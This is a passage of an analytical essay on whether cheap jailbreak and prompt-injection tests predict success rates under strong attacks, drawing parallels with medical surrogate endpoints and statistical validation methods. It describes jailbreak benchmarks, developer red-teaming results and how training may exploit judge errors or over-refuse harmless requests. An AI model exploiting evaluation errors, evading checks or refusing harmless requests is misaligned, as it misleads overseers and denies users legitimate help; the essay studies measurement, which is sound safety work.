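On plain requests, models were thirteen times as likely to give an unsafe answer about sexual content as about violent crime. They refused plain requests about violent crime very reliably, but under jailbreak attacks the unsafe-answer rates for the two categories were almost the same. This suggests that direct prompting may be a poor proxy for robustness under attack, although the comparison here is between kinds of harm, not between models.

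The gap between the rates of unsafe answers under attack and on plain requests is not a good target, because it can widen when a model improves. If a training change cuts unsafe answers to plain requests from 10% to 2% and leaves the rate under attack at 30%, the gap grows from 20 to 28 percentage points, though the model is no worse in either condition. The gap helps show where the model improved, but the rate under attack measures how often attacks still succeed.

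Three of the five larger models had negative gaps, meaning they gave fewer unsafe answers to attacks than to plain requests. The models may have recognized the attacks, failed to understand the disguised requests, or given answers that the judge misread. Maple and colleagues can't yet distinguish these explanations. They also warn that a developer can train a model to reject anything that looks like a jailbreak, even when the request inside is harmless, so they recommend reading the scores alongside measures of capability.

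The benchmark's attacker is deliberately limited. It sends one message, uses published techniques and never reacts to the model's answers. An earlier version found an average gap of 19.8 points, but its models, requests, attacks and judge were different, so the current version's lower figure is not evidence that models have improved.

### What leading developers report

System cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models, use several of these targets. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) separately evaluates static jailbreaks and jailbreaks that take several turns of conversation. OpenAI's October card, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), also includes multi-turn tests. Both models resisted these attacks better than GPT-5.6 Sol at every attack budget OpenAI tried, according to a Chinese news report by 鲍, *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*. Because risk curves can cross,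 improvement at every tested budget is much better evidence than improvement at one.

OpenAI also tested for prompt injection, a related attack that hides instructions in material the model reads. It used an automated attacker called GPT-Red both in these tests and in adversarial training, so the scores of 96% to 97% come partly from practice against the same kind of attacker.

Testing a model's weights shows what safety training achieved, while testing the public system shows what an ordinary attacker faces. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two configurations with identical weights, of which Fable, the public version, has additional safeguards that block risky work in biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement. Results can differ between configurations. Mythos 5.1 gave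 undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models, but did better on Anthropic's own website, where the system prompt contains safety instructions.

The card's summary reports that Anthropic found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak of Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards. This result describes the severity of the worst jailbreak testers found, so it can't be compared with an ASR, and its strength as evidence depends on how thoroughly they searched.

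Developers also report results for single techniques. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that after a jailbreak of Fable 5 led to US export controls, Anthropic added a classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. If the classifier failed at random in 1% of cases, an attacker who tried the technique 100 times would have a 63% chance of getting past it at least once. However, the failures may be concentrated in a few wordings, and a company can suspend an account after repeated attempts. The 99% figure also doesn't cover attackers who switch to a new technique.

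### The expensive measure is also a proxy

Even the best of these measurements does not capture harm. For a jailbreak to hurt anyone, a person has to want the information, obtain it, find that it works and act on it. ASR covers only the second step, and it weights every request equally, while real attackers concentrate on whatever works. If training blocks most of the prompts that produce a dangerous answer, Y falls, but one remaining prompt that people share online may do as much damage as before. Trials of blood-pressure drugs could count strokes among treated and untreated patients, but a developer has no comparable way to count the crimes that a training change prevented.

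When a developer shows that a cheap test S predicts Y, the result doesn't show that Y predicts harm. It also applies only to the attacker used to define Y. In the Qwen3 4B example, suppose JailBroken is the cheap test. Safety training lowered its ASR by 3 points. That drop correctly predicted the direction of change for PAIR, whose ASR fell by 23 points, but not for GCG, whose ASR rose by 31 points.

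Attackers also improve over time. Apart from judge errors, the ASR that testers reach is a lower bound on what a better attacker could reach with the same access. A drop in this lower bound does not establish any drop in a better attacker's success rate. If testers' success rate falls from 70% to 30% after a training change, a better attacker's may have fallen from 80% to 35% or stayed at 80%. A claim that S is valid therefore has to name the attacker, the budget, the criterion for success and the system under test, and new evidence about Y can overturn the claim even if S and the model have not changed.

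## Medical treatments that improved a biomarker and failed patients

Doctors have often prescribed a treatment because it improved a biomarker, and learned only from later trials whether it helped patients. Those trials measured both the treatment's effect on the biomarker (ΔS) and its effect on patients' health (ΔY). A developer needs the same comparison before relying on a cheap jailbreak metric. In the best-known cases, the biomarker improved as intended, but treated patients died or broke bones more often than those who didn't get the treatment.

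### Extra heartbeats and sudden death

Many heart attack survivors have extra heartbeats that begin in the heart's lower chambers, and these survivors are more likely to die suddenly. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppress the extra beats. *Biomarkers and surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (Fleming and Powers, 2012) reports that doctors were giving the two drugs to more than 250,000 Americans a year before anyone had shown that patients lived longer on them. Veeva's registry entry, *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, describes an earlier pilot study that compared four drugs with placebo in 500 patients, too few to show an effect on deaths.

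The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial was much larger. Its researchers first gave patients a drug openly and used heart recordings to check whether it suppressed their extra heartbeats. By March 1989, a drug had done so in 1,727 of 2,309 patients, according to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989). The researchers randomly assigned only those 1,727 to continue with a drug or switch to a placebo, so everyone who stayed on a drug had already shown the desired change in the biomarker.

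After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 22 of the 725 taking placebo. The organizers stopped that part of the trial. The final analysis, which NEJM Journal Watch summarizes, covered 1,498 patients.

| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular heartbeat | 43 | 16 |
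| Other heart disease | 17 | 5 |
| Other causes | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 | 26 |

The drugs increased the kind of death that doctors hoped to prevent. DeMets and colleagues write that the drugs tripled the death rate, but in the final count it was 2.4 times the rate on placebo. If the pilot study divided its patients evenly, each group had about 100 people. At these death rates, about eight patients on a drug and three or four on placebo would have died within ten months, a difference that chance could easily produce.

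Side effects would not have given much warning either, because fainting, heart failure and nonfatal heart attacks were about equally common in both groups. The investigators did not know how the drugs caused the extra deaths, though some of those deaths followed a new heart attack. Fleming and Powers think the likely cause was some effect of the drugs other than suppressing extra beats.

### Torcetrapib and HDL cholesterol

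People with low HDL cholesterol, the "good" kind, have more heart attacks. According to NEJM Journal Watch, this is true even of patients whose LDL, the "bad" kind, has already been lowered by a statin. Raising HDL therefore looked like a promising next step. Torcetrapib raises it by blocking CETP, a protein that moves cholesterol out of HDL particles.

In the ILLUMINATE trial, researchers randomly assigned 15,067 people at high cardiovascular risk to take either torcetrapib with a statin or the statin alone. After a year, cholesterol readings had improved in the torcetrapib group, with HDL up 72% and LDL down 25%. But the death rate was 58% higher than in the statin-only group (95% confidence interval 14% to 119%), and the rate of major cardiovascular events was 25% higher. The trial ended early, in December 2006.

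Torcetrapib also raised systolic blood pressure by 5.4 points, which looked like an obvious explanation. But the American College of Cardiology's *ILLUMINATE Presented at AHA 2007* (2010) reports that patients with larger increases died less often than those with smaller ones. The investigators also suspected the drug's effect on aldosterone, a hormone that regulates salt, and the blocking of CETP itself, but they could not determine the cause.

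Whatever caused the deaths, the increase in HDL may not have helped patients. In an editorial on the trial, Rader mentions imaging studies in which torcetrapib had no effect on the progression of arterial disease. Even without its side effects, the drug might therefore have produced an empty proxy gain, an improvement in the biomarker that doesn't benefit patients.

### Fluoride and bone density

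Osteoporosis makes bones less dense and easier to break. Fluoride stimulates the body to build bone, and doctors had used it against osteoporosis for over 30 years, according to Cochrane, an organization that reviews medical evidence. Kleerekoper, who tested fluoride in 84 women, explained that it was expected to reduce spinal fractures because it increases bone mass in the spine, and studies without control groups had suggested fewer fractures.

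Riggs, O'Fallon and colleagues (1994) reanalyzed their four-year trial of 202 women in *Clinical trial of fluoride therapy in postmenopausal osteoporotic women*. They randomly assigned half the women to 75 mg of sodium fluoride a day and half to placebo, and gave everyone calcium. Fluoride increased bone density by 35% in the lower spine and 12% at the neck of the thigh bone. But the fluoride group had 163 new spinal fractures and the placebo group had 136, a difference that chance could explain. The fluoride group also had three times as many fractures elsewhere, 72 compared with 24.

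Part of the explanation is where the new bone formed. Fluoride added spongy inner bone, the main type in the spine, but density fell by 4% in the shaft of the forearm, which is mostly hard outer bone. The new bone may also have been weaker than ordinary bone. A spine scan would have shown a large improvement but neither of these problems.

The reanalysis suggests that higher bone density predicted fewer fractures up to a point. Riggs and colleagues grouped their observations by spinal density. As average density rose from 0.6 to 1.2 grams per square centimeter, spinal fractures fell to 24 per 100 person-years, but the group with the highest density, 1.6, had 52. Denser bone was associated with fewer fractures except where density had risen quickly or blood fluoride had risen a lot.

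Goodhart's law would predict this pattern, in which a measure is informative over one range and misleading once a treatment pushes it further. The evidence for it is weaker than the trial's main result, because the researchers did not assign women to reach different bone densities. They thought lower doses of fluoride might moderately reduce spinal fractures. However, *Fluoride for the Treatment of Postmenopausal Osteoporotic Fractures* (Haguenauer, Welch and Shea, 2000) pooled the available trials and found no reduction in spinal fractures, and more fractures elsewhere as the dose increased.

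### Adjusting treatment to reach a target reading

In some anemia and diabetes trials, doctors adjusted each patient's treatment to bring a laboratory reading closer to normal. These trials resemble training a model against a metric more closely than fixed-dose trials do.

People with kidney failure often become anemic. Those with a higher hematocrit, the share of blood volume taken up by red cells, tend to live longer. The drug Epogen raises hematocrit by stimulating red cell production. In the Normal Hematocrit trial, researchers gave 1,233 patients either standard doses or higher doses intended to raise their hematocrit to normal.

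In a talk published in the Institute of Medicine's *Perspectives on Biomarker and Surrogate Endpoint Evaluation* (2011), the biostatistician Thomas Fleming noted that patients in the trial whose hematocrit was ten points higher had a 30% lower risk of death. The higher doses raised hematocrit by almost ten points, so one would expect them to cut deaths by at least 25%. Instead, Fleming and Powers report that the rate of death or heart attack rose by 30%, or 38 more patients.

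Hematocrit correlated with survival at both doses, but the correlation did not predict the effect of raising the dose. Patients whose blood responded well to the drug were probably healthier to begin with, while the higher doses harmed patients in other ways, including by causing blood clots. Fleming and Powers list three more trials in which aggressive use of such drugs improved hematocrit and worsened survival.

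Doctors usually monitor diabetes by measuring glycated hemoglobin (HbA1c), which reflects average blood sugar over several months. Patients with higher HbA1c have more heart attacks and strokes. *Effects of intensive glucose lowering in type 2 diabetes* (Gerstein, Miller and colleagues, 2008) tested whether lowering HbA1c to normal would prevent these events. The trial randomly assigned 10,251 patients to a target below 6% or a target between 7% and 7.9%. Within a year, median HbA1c in the group with the lower target had fallen from 8.1% to 6.4%.

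After about three and a half years, Gerstein and colleagues counted 257 deaths in the intensive group and 203 in the standard group. The death rate was 22% higher with intensive treatment, with a confidence interval of 1% to 46%, so the evidence of harm is less certain than in the heartbeat trial. Intensive treatment did not significantly reduce major cardiovascular events. Dangerously low blood sugar was more common with intensive treatment and seemed a likely cause, but NEJM Journal Watch reports that it accounted for few of the deaths.

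### When a biomarker favors the wrong treatment

A biomarker can also mislead when both treatments work. Fleming and Powers describe a Swedish trial of two whooping cough vaccines. SmithKline Beecham's vaccine produced stronger antibody responses on two leading measures but prevented only 58% of cases, while Aventis Pasteur's prevented 85%. The Aventis vaccine probably did better because it also triggered immune responses to parts of the bacterium that those measures did not cover. Anyone choosing by antibody levels would have picked the less effective vaccine. A developer who uses a jailbreak metric to choose between two safety-trained checkpoints could make the same mistake, even if both are more robust than the original model.

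The time of measurement can matter as much as the choice of biomarker. Reteplase and alteplase dissolve the clots that cause heart attacks. In one trial, reteplase restored normal blood flow in 60% of patients after 90 minutes, compared with 45% for alteplase. Yet in a trial of 15,000 patients, 7.43% of those on reteplase and 7.22% of those on alteplase died within 30 days. Researchers re-examined the earlier trial and found that at 30 minutes, only 27% of patients on reteplase had normal flow, compared with 39% on alteplase.

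Sometimes a treatment helps patients without measurably improving a biomarker. Children with chronic granulomatous disease get repeated serious infections because their immune cells kill bacteria poorly. Researchers considered judging the drug gamma interferon by whether it improved bacterial killing, which would have allowed a shorter trial. They counted infections instead and found a 70% reduction but no detectable effect on bacterial killing, so relying on the biomarker would have led them to reject a treatment that worked.

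### Biomarkers that held up

Trials have also produced good evidence for some biomarkers. One of the strongest is how fast kidney function declines, which doctors track by estimating the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), the amount of blood the kidneys filter per minute. Kidney failure can take 10 to 20 years to develop, so a trial that waits for it is often impractical.

*Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment and reimbursement of treatments* (Taylor, Heerspink and colleagues, 2025) reviews an analysis of individual patient data from 66 randomized trials. Treatments that better slowed the three-year decline in GFR also did more to prevent kidney failure and other signs of severe kidney damage. Effects on the decline accounted for 97% of the variation in effects on those outcomes (interval 82% to 100%). Slowing the decline by an extra 0.75 milliliters per minute each year,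 adjusted for body size, was associated with a 23% lower rate of those outcomes.

This success makes biological sense, since nobody can reach kidney failure without losing kidney function. But some of the agreement comes from measuring nearly the same thing twice, because the combined outcome includes a very low GFR and a doubling of creatinine, a blood measure from which doctors estimate GFR. Similarly, Fleming said of colon cancer that "surrogates tend to work best where you need them the least", because recurrence predicts survival well but doesn't occur much earlier than death.

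Even here, the result depends on how GFR decline is measured. Many treatments cause an immediate change in GFR that differs from their long-term effect. When researchers used only the rate of decline after that early change, the share of variation explained fell from 97% to 55%.

Blood pressure is less directly connected to the outcomes it predicts, so validating it required broader evidence. In 2005, an FDA advisory committee considered studies with 500,000 participants in total. Fleming and Powers explain that researchers examined five drug classes separately because each could have side effects that a blood pressure reading would miss. Blood pressure predicted effects on stroke very well, effects on heart attacks and deaths less well, and effects on heart failure poorly. We therefore need to specify the outcome when we call blood pressure a valid surrogate, just as we need to specify the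 attacker when we make a claim about a jailbreak metric.

The same is true of HbA1c. Fleming and Powers accept it as a valid surrogate for the damage to small blood vessels that harms the eyes and kidneys in diabetes. But it did not predict deaths in Gerstein and colleagues' trial, and the diabetes drug rosiglitazone lowered HbA1c while apparently increasing the risk of heart disease and death.

### One biomarker, different drugs

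LDL cholesterol is the clearest example of a biomarker whose validity depends on the treatment. Fleming compared three generations of treatment in his Institute of Medicine talk.

| Treatment | Change in LDL | Effect on deaths from all causes |
|---|---|---|
| Diet and early drugs, such as fibrates and resins | −10% | No overall change |
| Statins | −30% | Fewer deaths |
| Torcetrapib added to a statin | −25% | More deaths |

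The early treatments reduced deaths from heart disease, but deaths from other causes rose. They also lowered LDL only slightly, which could explain why they failed. But torcetrapib failed too, and it lowered LDL by almost as large a percentage as statins do, although from an already low level. Fleming and Powers use "bridging" to mean judging one class of drugs by a biomarker validated for another, and they warn that it can fail when the two classes have different side effects.

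Bone density has both failed and succeeded as a surrogate for fractures. In December 2025, the FDA (2025) qualified hip bone density as a validated surrogate. New osteoporosis drugs for women past menopause can now qualify for approval based on the change in density over 24 months. *Proxy Praxis*, from the Washington think tank IFP, notes that this took researchers 12 years and that no other surrogate for pivotal trials has completed the FDA's qualification program.

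Much of the evidence comes from *Treatment-related changes in total hip bone mineral density are applicable to trials* (Vilaca, Lui and colleagues, 2025), which analyzed 22 placebo-controlled trials with 122,235 participants. Differences in hip density after 24 months accounted for 73% of the variation in the drugs' effects on spinal fractures. The interval is wide, from 33% to 84%, because only 14 of the trials had the necessary data. Vilaca and colleagues conclude that density predicts fracture prevention whatever the drug's mechanism, but 12 of those 14 trials tested drugs that slow the breakdown of bone in similar ways.

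None of the 22 trials tested fluoride. Vilaca and colleagues estimate that a drug can be expected to reduce fractures if it raises hip density by about 2 percentage points more than placebo over two years. Fluoride's 12% gain at the neck of the thigh bone would easily have passed that threshold, even allowing for differences in measurement method and timing. Fluoride also stimulates the body to build bone, as does teriparatide, a drug in the analysis that fitted the general trend. Knowing that a drug builds bone would therefore not have been enough to guarantee that its density gain would reduce fractures. *Rethinking bone quality after FDA qualification of total hip BMD* (Kawaguchi, 2026) similarly cautions that a drug with a truly new mechanism may need further evidence.

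In cancer trials, researchers often use progression-free survival, the time until a patient's cancer grows or the patient dies, as a proxy for how long patients live. The FDA gave bevacizumab accelerated approval for advanced breast cancer in 2008 because it lengthened progression-free survival. Belin, Tan and colleagues (2020) recount in *Progression-free survival as a surrogate for overall survival in oncology trials* that the agency withdrew that approval in 2011, after further trials found a smaller gain in progression-free survival than expected and no improvement in overall survival.

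Progression-free survival is a better proxy for overall survival in some cancers and treatments than in others. *Surrogate endpoints in mature B-cell neoplasms* (Simon, Al-Sawaf and colleagues, 2024) reports that effects on progression-free survival accounted for 56% of the variation in effects on overall survival in chronic lymphocytic leukemia, but only 15% in follicular lymphoma. For checkpoint inhibitors, which help the immune system attack tumors, DeMets and colleagues cite a correlation of 0.42 across trials in advanced solid cancers. These drugs can have long-term effects that an early measurement misses, so evidence from chemotherapy does not apply to them.

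Researchers don't always apply these standards. Belin and colleagues reviewed 91 studies of progression-free survival as a surrogate. Of the 47 that called it valid, 15 reported no figure that met even the reviewers' lenient threshold.

HIV researchers had to choose between two biomarkers: the count of CD4 cells, a type of immune cell, and viral load, the amount of virus in the blood. Pregnant women with a low CD4 count are more likely to pass the virus to their babies. But Fleming and Powers explain that raising the count with a drug late in pregnancy would not protect the baby, because the mother's viral load drives both the low count and the transmission. Viral load is the better proxy, though it too has limits. Fleming thought that keeping it undetectable for a year would probably predict fewer AIDS-related illnesses and deaths in patients with very low CD4 counts.

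### Where the comparison with model training breaks down

These cases show that a treatment can harm patients even when the proxy correlates strongly with the outcome, the mechanism is plausible and the proxy improves greatly. They do not show how often proxies fail, because torcetrapib and encainide are famous for how bad their results were, and many other biomarkers have never been checked.

Medicine also has established drug classes. Drugs in one class usually act on the same molecule, so researchers can say in advance which trials are relevant to a new drug. Training methods have no such classes. Two developers may both describe their method as adversarial training while using different attacks, data and judges, and the fluoride example suggests that a shared general description is not enough to make one method's results relevant to the other.

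In other respects, developers can test a change more easily than medical researchers can. They can train the same starting model with and without the change and send both versions identical requests, whereas no patient can both take a drug and not take it. They also don't have to wait years for an outcome, since even Beyer and colleagues' six-attack test takes only days per model.

The most important difference is that AI developers can optimize a proxy more directly than drug companies or doctors can. Drug companies select compounds for their effect on a biomarker, and doctors adjust doses to reach a target reading. But they have a limited number of compounds and doses to choose from, and a drug rarely improves a cholesterol reading by exploiting an error in the laboratory test. A developer can calculate how each of a model's billions of weights affects a training score, then adjust them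 all to improve it. If the judge makes systematic errors, the training may exploit them. A proxy that remained reliable under the weaker optimization in drug development might therefore fail when developers train a model against it.

Unlike patients, attackers also adapt to defeat a defense. The closest medical parallel is that viruses and tumors can evolve resistance, but attackers can study a defense, find what it fails to cover and tell others. The relation between blood pressure and stroke should be much the same next year as this year. A jailbreak metric validated against this year's attackers may stop predicting their success rates once they change their methods, even if the developer never trains on the metric.

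## Association between proxy and target within individuals

In 1989, the biostatistician Ross Prentice published a formal test of whether a proxy can replace a target. The test needs only one trial, as long as researchers record both the proxy and the target for every patient. A developer can collect similar data by sending the same requests to one model under a cheap attack and a strong one. This is far easier than gathering results from many trials or training changes, but it reveals less about whether the next change will work.

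### Prentice's criteria

Prentice wanted any valid test for a treatment effect on the proxy to be a valid test for an effect on the target too. Let Z be 1 for patients who receive the treatment and 0 for the others. Buyse and Molenberghs (1998), in *Criteria for the Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Randomized Experiments*, set out his four conditions:

1. The treatment affects the target: P(Y | Z) ≠ P(Y)
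2. The treatment affects the proxy: P(S | Z) ≠ P(S)
3. The proxy predicts the target: P(Y | S) ≠ P(Y)
4. Among patients with the same proxy value, the target does not depend on the treatment: P(Y | S, Z) = P(Y | S)

The fourth condition is the demanding one. For blood pressure, it means that two groups of patients with the same reading have the same risk of stroke, even if one group needed a drug to reach it. If S and Y are both yes-or-no outcomes, it follows that

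ΔY = [P(Y = 1 | S = 1) − P(Y = 1 | S = 0)] × ΔS

Suppose 80% of patients with a bad reading fall ill, compared with 20% of the rest. A treatment that reduces bad readings by 10 percentage points then reduces illness by 6 points. It can't improve the proxy without improving the target, because the target changes with the proxy at a fixed rate.

That guarantee weakens when the proxy has more than two levels. In an invented example from Buyse and Molenberghs, a treatment moves some patients from the proxy's middle category to the best and others to the worst. The proxy predicts the target and the fourth condition holds, yet 56% of patients have the bad outcome with or without the treatment. The same could happen with a judge that grades answers from 0 to 2.

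### How much of the effect the proxy explains

Buyse and Molenberghs apply the criteria to a trial of interferon in 190 people with macular degeneration, a disease that gradually destroys vision. The proxy is losing at least two lines on an eye chart by six months, and the target is losing at least three lines by one year.

| | Placebo (103 patients) | Interferon (87 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Lost two lines by six months (S) | 37% | 54% |
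| Lost three lines by one year (Y) | 38% | 54% |
| Y among patients with the early loss | 30 of 38 (79%) | 38 of 47 (81%) |
| Y among patients without it | 9 of 65 (14%) | 9 of 40 (23%) |

Interferon made patients' vision worse, and the early measurement showed this almost exactly. The first three conditions clearly hold. The fourth requires the two percentages in each of the last two rows to be equal, and the differences are small enough for chance to explain (p = 0.34). But a small trial will often miss a real difference, so a poor proxy can pass this test because the researchers enrolled too few patients.

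Freedman, Graubard and Schatzkin therefore proposed in 1992 to estimate how much of the treatment's effect the proxy accounts for. If β is the treatment's effect on the target, and βₛ is its effect among patients with the same proxy value, the proportion explained is

PE = (β − βₛ) / β

Prentice's fourth condition corresponds to a proportion explained (PE) of 1. In the eye trial, interferon multiplied the odds of losing three lines of vision by 1.93 overall, and by 1.44 among patients with the same six-month result. The logarithms of these ratios are 0.66 and 0.36, so PE is 1 − 0.36/0.66, or 0.45. Its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.30 to 4.35, which covers the whole range from 0 to 1. With ten times as many patients and the same percentages, the interval would still run from 0.22 to 0.75.

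Dividing by β, the effect on the target, causes much of this imprecision, because trials rarely measure that effect accurately. Freedman and colleagues suggested that the effect should be more than four times its standard error. Buyse and Molenberghs point out that researchers who know the effect that well hardly need a surrogate.

A "proportion" of 4.35 also looks like a mistake, but the formula allows it. Taylor, Wang and Thiébaut (2005), in *Counterfactual Links to the Proportion of Treatment Effect Explained by a Surrogate*, study an alternative version that makes the reason easier to see:

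PE = (ΔS × γ) / ΔY

Here γ is the difference in the rate of Y between untreated patients with and without S. The numerator is the change in the target predicted from the proxy, and the denominator is the actual change. Suppose safety training lowers S by 20 points and γ is 0.5, so the predicted fall in Y is 10 points. If Y falls by 20 points, PE is 50%. If it falls by only 2 points, PE is 500%, and if it rises by 5 points, PE is −200%. A very high value can therefore mean that most of the proxy's improvement did not carry over to the target.

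This version gives 0.69 for the eye trial instead of 0.45, so the result also depends on the formula. Its value stays between 0 and 1 if three conditions hold: the treatment doesn't worsen the proxy, a better proxy goes with a better target in both groups, and the treatment doesn't worsen the target among patients with the same proxy value. The last condition rules out harmful side effects that the proxy misses, which are a main reason for distrusting proxies.

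Buyse and Molenberghs recommend reporting two other quantities instead. One is the association between proxy and target among patients on the same treatment. In the eye trial, patients with early vision loss had 18.5 times the odds of later loss (interval 8.9 to 38.8). The other is the treatment's effect on the target divided by its effect on the proxy, which was 0.94 (interval 0.20 to 3.15). The trial's 190 patients were more than enough to show that early loss predicts later loss, but showing how the treatment's two effects are related would take far more.

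### Principal surrogates

Prentice's fourth condition also has a problem that a larger trial would not solve. The condition compares treated and untreated patients with the same proxy value after treatment begins, and these patients may differ in other ways. Someone whose vision holds up on a harmful drug may have had milder disease than someone whose vision holds up on placebo. Gilbert and Hudgens, in *Evaluating Causal Effect Predictiveness of Candidate Surrogate Endpoints*, explain that such comparisons mix the effect of the treatment with differences between the patients.

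In 2002, Frangakis and Rubin proposed a causal alternative. They group patients by the pair of values the proxy S would take in each patient with and without the treatment. S is a principal surrogate if the treatment has no average effect on the target Y among patients whose S it would leave unchanged. Gilbert and Hudgens also require that a large enough effect on S come with an effect on Y.

Researchers can observe only one of the two values for each patient. For HIV vaccines, Gilbert and Hudgens therefore suggest estimating the missing immune response from a measurement taken before vaccination, which requires further assumptions. A principal surrogate is also not necessarily a good predictor. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) cites counterexamples by Pearl and Bareinboim, including a proxy that meets the definition but is useless for prediction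 and another that reliably predicts treatment effects without meeting it.

### A perfect correlation that gives the wrong answer

Baker and Kramer (2003) show in *A perfect correlate does not a surrogate make* that even a perfect correlation between S and Y doesn't make these complications unimportant, though some medical researchers have believed that a high enough correlation would. They imagine a trial in which the treated patients all lie on one straight line relating S to Y and the untreated patients all lie on another. If the treated patients' line is steeper, the treatment can lower S and raise Y.

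An invented example with three requests shows how this could happen to a developer. S is the chance that a model gives a harmful answer to the plain request, and Y is the chance that it does so under a strong attack.

| Request | S before training | Y before training | S after training | Y after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 20% | 5% | 20% |
| B | 20% | 40% | 15% | 60% |
| C | 30% | 60% | 25% | 100% |
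| Average | 20% | 40% | 15% | 60% |

Y is always twice S before training and four times S afterward. The correlation across requests is exactly 1 both times, and S improves on every request, yet average Y rises from 40% to 60%. A developer who had measured Y only before training would have predicted a fall to 30%.

Baker and Kramer describe a realistic way the slope could change. Adenomas are growths in the bowel, some of which turn into cancer. A drug that mainly prevents harmless adenomas lowers their number, but those that remain are more dangerous on average. Similarly, in a trial of finasteride for preventing prostate cancer, men taking the drug had fewer prostate cancers than men on placebo, but a larger share had high-grade disease. So the number of cancers alone was a poor guide to how many men would die of the disease.

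The proxy gives the right answer if the two lines coincide, which is Prentice's fourth condition. It can also be right if researchers know both lines from earlier trials, but Baker and Kramer think researchers rarely will, because different treatments will probably produce different lines.

### Requests as individuals

In jailbreak testing, harmful requests correspond to patients. Beyer and colleagues ran all their attacks on the same requests but report correlations across models, not across requests.

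Developers can send the same request to the model before and after training, so they can observe both proxy values that Frangakis and Rubin's method needs. Unless the model always gives the same answer, they should score several answers per request, because random variation between single answers could hide a real association. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) reports that for nearly one in five prompts, judge scores ranged from the minimum to the maximum across ten answers.

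Request-level data can show whether the cheap test identifies the requests on which a model is vulnerable. If it does, developers can spend their budget for strong attacks on those requests. The data can also show on which requests a training change made the model more robust. But even a cheap test that doesn't predict results for individual requests can correctly show whether the change improved robustness overall.

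In the earlier example, training lowers S from 2% to 0.5% and Y from 70% to 30%. With 200 requests, harmful answers fall from 4 to 1 on the cheap test and from 140 to 60 under strong attack. At most five requests can have changed result on the cheap test, so at least 75 of the net reduction of 80 in Y must come from requests on which S stayed the same. If the strong attack initially succeeded on all four requests that produced harmful answers on the cheap test, PE is about 1%. The cheap test isn't a principal surrogate and fails Prentice's fourth condition, but it correctly indicated that the training helped.

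This can happen because a result that is almost always zero gives little information about individual requests, while the total may still reflect how cautious the model is overall. A finer score for each request, such as Kapoor and colleagues' estimate of the probability of a harmful answer, might give more information.

The opposite error is to treat a high correlation across requests as evidence about training. Some requests are harder to jailbreak than others on most models, and *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) found that the order of difficulty typically had a rank correlation of 0.6 to 0.8 between models. A cheap attack and a strong one may rank requests similarly because developers guard some subjects more closely than others. A new training method could halve Y on every request, or leave it unchanged, without altering the correlation between the two attacks.

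Item response theory, a method from educational testing, makes the necessary assumption explicit. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, applied it to eight safety benchmarks and 192 models, using the formula

P(safe answer) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's overall level on a benchmark, b is the difficulty of the request, and a is how sharply the request separates safer models from less safe ones. About ten requests chosen for each model were enough to estimate its score on several benchmarks, at 1% to 3% of the full cost.

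The formula treats a and b as fixed, so a new model can differ from the old ones only in θ. Training a model on particular requests would break this assumption, because those requests would become easy for that model even if it were no safer on others. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues caution that a short test's success does not show that its requests will stay informative for future models.

Their method can flag models with an unusual pattern of answers, such as failing easy requests while passing hard ones. It caught at least 80% of cases where a system prompt told a model to be more cautious on only some requests. In principle, a similar check could reveal that a developer had trained on part of a test, but they warn that it might miss a model trained to evade it.

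### Four kinds of validity claim

Schultzberg distinguishes four claims people can make about an evaluation, each with its own kind of evidence. Applied to jailbreak metrics, they are as follows.

| Level | Unit | Evidence for a jailbreak metric |
|---|---|---|
| Output | One answer | The judge agrees with people about whether it is harmful |
| Cross-system | One model | The cheap test ranks models as strong attacks do |
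| Unit | One request, before or after a training change | S accounts for the change's effect on Y |
| Trial | One training change | ΔS predicts ΔY across many changes |

Comparisons between a judge and human labels, such as the one by Maple and colleagues, belong to the output level. Errors at this level can invalidate results at every level above it. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) found that changing the evaluation procedure moved the same family of attacks from the top of a ranking to the bottom. But a perfect judge would only make S and Y accurate, and would not make one predict the other.

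The rankings by Beyer and colleagues compare different systems, as does most work with item response theory. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) used the method to separate models that ordinary scores could not. On one benchmark, 67 of 77 models gave safe answers more than 95% of the time, yet their estimated θ ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. The method could therefore help with cheap tests on which every robust model scores close to zero. However, Spagliardi and colleagues judged their short tests by how well they reproduced rankings from the full benchmark, not by whether they predicted the effect of a training change.

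Schultzberg argues that developers of ordinary products have no natural way to test validity at the unit level, because their evaluations score answers while their outcomes measure users' behavior. Jailbreak testing is an exception, since an attack that takes little compute and a strong one can both be run on the same request. But Schultzberg proves that validity at the unit level is neither necessary nor sufficient for validity at the trial level.

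A developer deciding whether to keep a training change needs trial-level evidence. Manyara, Davies and colleagues likewise define a surrogate as a measure expected to predict treatment effects in *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* (2024). They also encourage trial teams to keep measuring the target as a secondary outcome, so that later researchers can check the surrogate against it.

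## Association between treatment effects across interventions

If a developer measures ΔS and ΔY for only one training change, almost any relation between the two could explain the result. Measurements from many changes, like results from many medical trials, can show how ΔY usually depends on ΔS.

### Effects within trials and the relation between them

Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues (2000), in *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments*, set out a model with two levels. At the lower level, they estimate the treatment's effects on the proxy and on the target in each trial. For patient j in trial i, with Z again marking who receives the treatment:

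Sᵢⱼ = mᵢ + ΔSᵢ × Zᵢⱼ + error

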